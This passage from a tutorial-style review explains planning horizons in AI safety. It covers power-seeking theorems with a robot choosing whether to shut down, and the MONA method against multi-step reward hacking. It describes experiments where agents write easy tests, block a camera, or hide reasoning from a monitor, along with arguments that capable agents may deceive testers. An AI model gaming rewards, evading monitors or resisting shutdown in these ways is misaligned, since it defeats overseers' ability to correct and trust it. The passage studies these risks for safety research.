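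To check the method, Hula and colleagues simulated players with known settings and tried to recover those settings. They recovered guilt reliably. Their most common error was to mistake an investor with a horizon of 7 for one with a horizon of 2 when the trustee's horizon was 2. An investor gains nothing by looking further ahead against such an impulsive partner, so both kinds of investor behave alike. Real investors might also stop planning far ahead once they notice that their partner is impulsive, in which case the short estimate would be correct.

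Choices that look planned may not involve simulating the future. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews a widely used experiment in which people make two choices in a row, which psychologists have used to separate planning from the habit of repeating whatever earned a reward. But some sophisticated forms of learning from past rewards can also produce choices that look planned, and planning with wrong beliefs about the task can look like habit. A person or program can also store long-range predictions of which states tend to follow which, and use them to respond to a change in a distant reward without simulating the steps in between.

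### Why far-sighted planners with different goals look alike

A far-sighted planner often benefits from reaching a state that leads to many others, whatever its goal. For example, travellers with different destinations may all begin by driving to the same motorway.

Imagine a robot that can shut down or keep running. If it shuts down, it stays shut down forever. If it keeps running, it enters a hallway, then chooses one of three rooms and stays there forever. Each of the five states (shutdown, the hallway and the three rooms) gives a reward for every step the robot spends in it. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to these states, and each represents a different goal.

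| γ | Assignments for which the robot should keep running | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 66 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 78 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 75% |

A myopic robot compares only the hallway with shutdown, so half of the reward assignments favour shutdown. At γ = 0.9, the choice depends on where the robot will spend the rest of its time, so it should shut down only if shutdown has a higher reward than all three rooms. Seeing it keep running therefore rules out only a quarter of the possible goals. Its choice of room is much more informative, because it shows which of the three has the highest reward.

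Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of this kind. One result holds at every discount factor, but only if the options after one action include a step-for-step copy of the options after the other, with different states in the same roles. The robot example does not meet this condition because the robot passes through the hallway before it can settle.

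Another result applies to agents that maximise average reward. It compares only the states or cycles where the agent can end up. If one set of these contains a matching copy of another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states, which makes the larger set strictly better whenever the smaller set was strictly better before the swap. Each rearrangement that favours the smaller set therefore has its own counterpart that favours the larger set.

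Turner and colleagues left open how far the average-reward result extends to optimal actions at discount factors just below 1. In the appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli strengthened that result for a similar small environment, raising the minimum share of rearrangements for which it holds from half to three quarters.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as

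(1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where V*(s) is the best return the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward for being there, and the average is over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has a power of 3/4, the expected highest reward among three rooms. Moving to a more powerful state is not always best for most goals, though. Turner and colleagues give an environment where it is usually a detour.

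### What counting goals leaves out

The theorems cover optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The 75% in the robot example is therefore not the probability that a real robot would resist shutdown.

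Trained agents may also be far from optimal. Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to other kinds of decision-maker, including ones that learn from experience. In 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the theorem, calling it technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gave an unrealistic picture of reward. Training uses reward to change what an agent does, but the trained agent need not be trying to maximise that reward.

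The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose shutdown in the robot example led instead to a choice of nine permanent dreams. A robot that maximised average reward would then choose shutdown for three quarters of the reward assignments, even though nothing outside the robot had changed. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally. In that case, an observer can no longer tell what most agents would do from the number of states, and needs to know which goals are likely.

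Thorstad also argues that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it by any means available. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other people and the law. In the theorem, such concerns would be part of the reward function, and counting rearrangements doesn't measure how often real agents have them.

### Agents that want only options

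Some researchers have built agents that keep their options open without any further goal. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's next n actions can carry about the resulting state. In an environment without randomness, this equals log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. In the robot example, one-step empowerment is 0 bits in shutdown and about 1.6 bits in the hallway, which leads to three rooms. The number n acts as a planning horizon, because options that take longer to reach don't count.

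Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a related idea, causal entropic forces, in 2013. In their simulations, these forces pushed systems towards states with a greater variety of possible future paths over a fixed period. A simulated cart kept a pole upright with no reward for balancing it. Many different movements remain possible from the upright position.

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by how well it could achieve a range of goals, while empowerment measures how much control it has over where it ends up. The two measures can rank states differently. Turner and colleagues also cite experiments in which artificial agents became helpful when they maximised a human player's empowerment and hostile when they minimised it.

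An empowerment-maximising robot would enter the hallway, just as a far-sighted robot would for most goals. An observer could try to tell them apart by letting the robot wait there. The empowerment-maximising robot would wait forever, because entering any room would leave it with no further choices. A far-sighted robot whose goal was to be in one of the rooms would go in.

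## Does short-sighted training prevent harmful long plans?

A shorter planning horizon can protect an agent from errors in its model of the world. Some safety researchers want to shorten the horizon used in training because the reward may also be wrong.

Training on long-run return reinforces any early step that makes later reward easier to earn. This is how a chess program learns to give up a pawn for a winning attack. But the same training also reinforces steps the designer did not want, such as covering a sensor that the reward depends on. Covering the sensor may earn nothing in itself, but the later rewards reinforce it.

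*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, an agent takes an undesired action that receives a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a better rating. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return. For example, an agent might cover a sensor and then exploit the blind spot, where neither step would produce the high return without the other.

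Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward. This is harder when the hack is spread over many steps, because each step may look harmless and early steps can interfere with how people evaluate later ones.

### How MONA trains an agent

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It is a training method that aims to prevent multi-step hacks even when nobody can detect them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent towards the action a in state s that has the highest value of

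r(s, a) + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the expected rewards on later steps. MONA replaces this with

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, but has to make the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards do not count. In practice, MONA splits each recorded episode into single steps and trains the agent on each step separately.

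Approval plays the same role as a leaf evaluation. In the 4-or-10 example, the first move to the right brings no reward, so a myopic agent normally goes left. If an overseer foresees the 10 and gives that move an approval of 7.29 (its value at γ = 0.9), the agent goes right.

Suppose the 10 comes from a flaw in the reward that the overseer doesn't know about. The overseer has no reason to approve of the first move, so the agent goes left. The agent also goes left if the 10 comes from a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

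Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the expected future return under the best policy. If approval instead equals the future return under an expert's policy, MONA's policy earns at least as much as the expert's. An agent trained this way can therefore do better than one that only imitates the expert.

### What the agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues state their safety claim in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher on its objective by controlling that quantity. They find these incentives by drawing a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. For a single decision, a control incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the quantity, to something that counts towards the agent's objective.

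Under ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later one. Each of these states affects a reward that counts towards the objective, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward.

Under MONA, the agent's objective includes only the current step's reward and approval. The agent has a control incentive over both, and over the current step's state, but not over later states or rewards, because no path in the causal diagram leads from them to its objective.

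Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. The theorem also assumes that approval does not depend on later outcomes, and it describes what the objective rewards, which is not necessarily what a trained agent does.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was mainly the share of these tests that it passed. The model could cheat by testing only a trivial case, such as an empty list, and writing a program that always returns zero.

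The score for the tests had one-tenth the weight of the score for the program. The table uses invented scores to show how this weighting can favour easy tests.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Easy | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total reward is higher. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests themselves, so it favours the thorough ones.

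Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on 649 problems and evaluated them on another 500. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much. Over ten runs with each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs, as measured by tests that the agents had not written. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the reward for the program influenced how the agent learned to write tests.

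A penalty on program length may have encouraged the ordinary agents to cheat. The penalty was 0.002 per character, so a 250-character program lost 0.5. Programs that only have to pass easy tests can be very short, so they lose less.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, the podcast host Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why its agents didn't write easy tests, since an easy test can still be correct. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried scoring correctness alone. If both kinds of test had earned the same reward, the result would have depended on which kind the model tended to write before training. MONA removes the extra reward for easy tests, but agents will write thorough ones only if something else favours them.

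The second experiment used a simulated 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5. Delivering two boxes therefore earns at least 1.5, while delivering one earns less than 1.

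Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that delivers one box and stops. With this approval, an agent trained with a horizon of one step did what the designers wanted, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without hacking.

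The safe horizon also depended on how hard it was to cheat. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacking. A developer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't use this relationship to choose a horizon, and can only choose cautiously.

In another test, the agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA stopped this behaviour, which shows that the method can remove a hack the agent already uses as well as prevent it from learning one.

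In a third experiment, ordinary training led a language model to hide part of its reasoning from a monitor, and MONA prevented this.

### Where approval can fail

MONA does not remove the incentive for single-step reward hacking. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, that some agents in the programming experiment wrote programs that just listed the right answer to each test. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but it would not stop a short hack. Large steps are also a risk, because an agent that can write and run a large program in one step may be able to do a lot of damage before the overseer gives any approval.

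The method also depends on the overseer judging a plan without using its results. Suppose the overseer rated a set of tests by having a frozen copy of the model write a program and counting how many of the tests the program passed. Easy tests would get the highest rating, and the agent would again learn to write them. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results a frozen model achieved, multi-step hacking returned.

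Several ways of evaluating an action fall between a pure forecast and a real outcome. An overseer might use a prediction market, where traders bet on how much reward an action will lead to. Traders who spotted a coming hack could correctly bet on a high reward without revealing how the agent would get it. The overseer would then approve the first step of the hack. A realistic simulation of the future has a similar weakness if the overseer looks only at the final result.

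Filan points out that a human forecast can fail in the same way. An overseer won't approve the first step of a hack if they don't foresee the high reward, or if they foresee both the reward and the cheating. But they may approve it if they foresee the reward and miss the cheating. For example, an overseer might correctly expect an AI's proposal for a new company structure to be profitable, without realising that the profits would come from fraud. Lindner considers this unlikely in most cases, but agrees that it can happen and says the team has no general method for choosing a safe form of approval.

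An agent can also reach a multi-step hack by accident, if each step towards it looks good on its own. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a shorter horizon always makes this less likely, because the effect of the horizon depends on the environment. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

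### Replacing perfect approval with a learned one

The approval in the camera experiment came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, but real overseers would have to estimate the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to learn it from examples by training two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

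| Training method | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the original result without independently repeating the training runs. Heath did repeat a simpler version of the experiment that uses no neural network.

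The agent in the third row never hacked the reward, but it failed most of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, enough for about 31 full-length episodes, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. As Heath notes, an agent that can't do the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. With more training, it might have learned the intended behaviour or learned to exploit errors in the classifiers. Most of Heath's results also come from a single run per setting, so they are better evidence that the experiment is possible than of how safe learned approval is.

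### Far-sighted behaviour from a short-sighted objective

MONA relies on the training process to follow its short-sighted objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that training can fail to follow such an objective even in a very simple task. At each step, an agent chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one.

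| Previous action | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now than cooperating, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent should therefore cooperate only if its discount factor γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a truly myopic agent should always defect.

With a standard learning method, agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many agents then learned to cooperate, although each was still learning with γ = 0. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so cooperative agents tended to survive and be copied. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation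 more common.

Krueger and colleagues call the reward for cooperating a hidden incentive. Cooperation would improve the agent's performance, but a myopic learning method does not respond to the incentive. Adding a second process that selects agents by their results can reveal the incentive without changing the reward or γ.

The same could happen with MONA. If developers train several versions of an agent and keep whichever gets the best final results, they are selecting for long-run success, even if each version learned from one step at a time.

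Far-sighted behaviour also appeared without any selection between agents. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, again with γ = 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent could not observe its previous action but usually repeated it, so its estimate for defecting came mostly from defecting twice in a row, which earns −0.5. Its estimate for cooperating came mostly from cooperating twice in a row, which earns 0. The agent therefore attributed the effect of its previous action to its current one.

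To counter hidden incentives, Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then went to whichever agent arrived next. This reduced cooperation to near the level of the standard method in most settings, though cooperation was sometimes as high as 20% with small populations and very frequent replacement.

The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommending an article increased users' interest in its topic and affected how often they came back. With population-based training, the recommender became more accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster. The recommender's task was only to predict clicks, and users whose interests had narrowed were easier to predict.

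Short-sighted training can also leave previously learned behaviour in place. A language model learns to write coherent paragraphs by predicting one token at a time, partly because the people whose text it imitates were planning ahead. If such a model already pursues a long-term goal, MONA does not reward it for doing so, but may not remove the goal. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could reason about its goals within a single step and choose an action that commits it to a longer plan.

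### Shortening the planner's horizon instead

A designer can also limit how far ahead a system plans when it acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes designs for hypothetical AI systems that match or exceed humans at general problem solving. A counterfactual planner works out the best action in a model that deliberately differs from the real world, then takes that action in the real world. One of the designs is a planner with a short time horizon, which chooses as if nothing after the next few steps mattered, although the real world continues.

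MONA limits which behaviour is rewarded in training, but not how far ahead the trained agent looks. A short-horizon planner limits the calculation itself, so engineers can check the limit directly. The limit is effective only if no other part of the system carries information about later outcomes. MuZero's search, for example, covers few moves, but its leaf evaluation includes expected rewards from far beyond them. A planner with a learned leaf evaluation could therefore still choose the first step of a reward hack that takes many steps.

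Without a leaf evaluation or approval, a short horizon can make a planner useless. In the camera gridworld, if an agent's horizon ends before a box can reach the hole, the only reward it can plan with is the penalty for each step. Farquhar and colleagues found that agents trained without approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

### The case for training on long-run results

Long-horizon training can discover good strategies that no overseer would have recommended. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to learn such a move, because the overseer would have to see its value in advance.

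Filan is less sure. Lee thought hard about the move when he saw it, and commentators found it unusual but did not dismiss it. A top player might therefore have given it some approval. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, then measuring how far it surpasses that amateur. This would give a better idea of how much ability a system loses under MONA.

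Lindner expects MONA could still produce systems well above human level, because people can often recognise a good idea they could not have come up with. For example, Lindner finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to write one. This argument is weaker for plans whose value becomes clear only after many steps, which are the plans where long-horizon training is most useful.

The case for long-horizon training is strongest when designers can measure success accurately. A Go program's designers want it to win, so they would gain little safety from restricting its plans. In the programming experiment, by contrast, the agents that earned more reward wrote worse programs, so short-sighted training produced agents that were more useful as well as safer.

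Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems with strategies too complex for people to evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because developers could still find and correct most reward hacking. They warned against training an agent to satisfy a weak monitor in the meantime, since the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour. They compared this to using a weak antibiotic, which can leave behind resistant bacteria.

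### Restricting agents that plan far ahead

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose legal limits on building long-term planning agents (*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, *Science*). They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control. One reason to expect this is that keeping options open is useful to an agent whatever its goal.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents, because an agent that plans beyond the end of a test could behave well until the test is over. They therefore propose prohibiting developers from building such agents, strictly controlling the resources needed to build them, and making reporting mandatory.

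A rule about long-term planning agents needs a way to identify them, and no single setting is enough to do that. OpenAI Five used no search, but its training objective covered many minutes of play. Krueger and colleagues' agents could act far-sightedly even with a discount factor (γ) of 0. A MONA agent might carry out a long plan because an overseer approved of every step, and a regulator would have to decide whether that makes it a long-term planning agent.

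*Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. A regulator could observe these sequences without knowing how an agent was trained or how far ahead it computes. But an agent can take a long sequence of actions without looking far ahead, for example by fixing one reported error after another.
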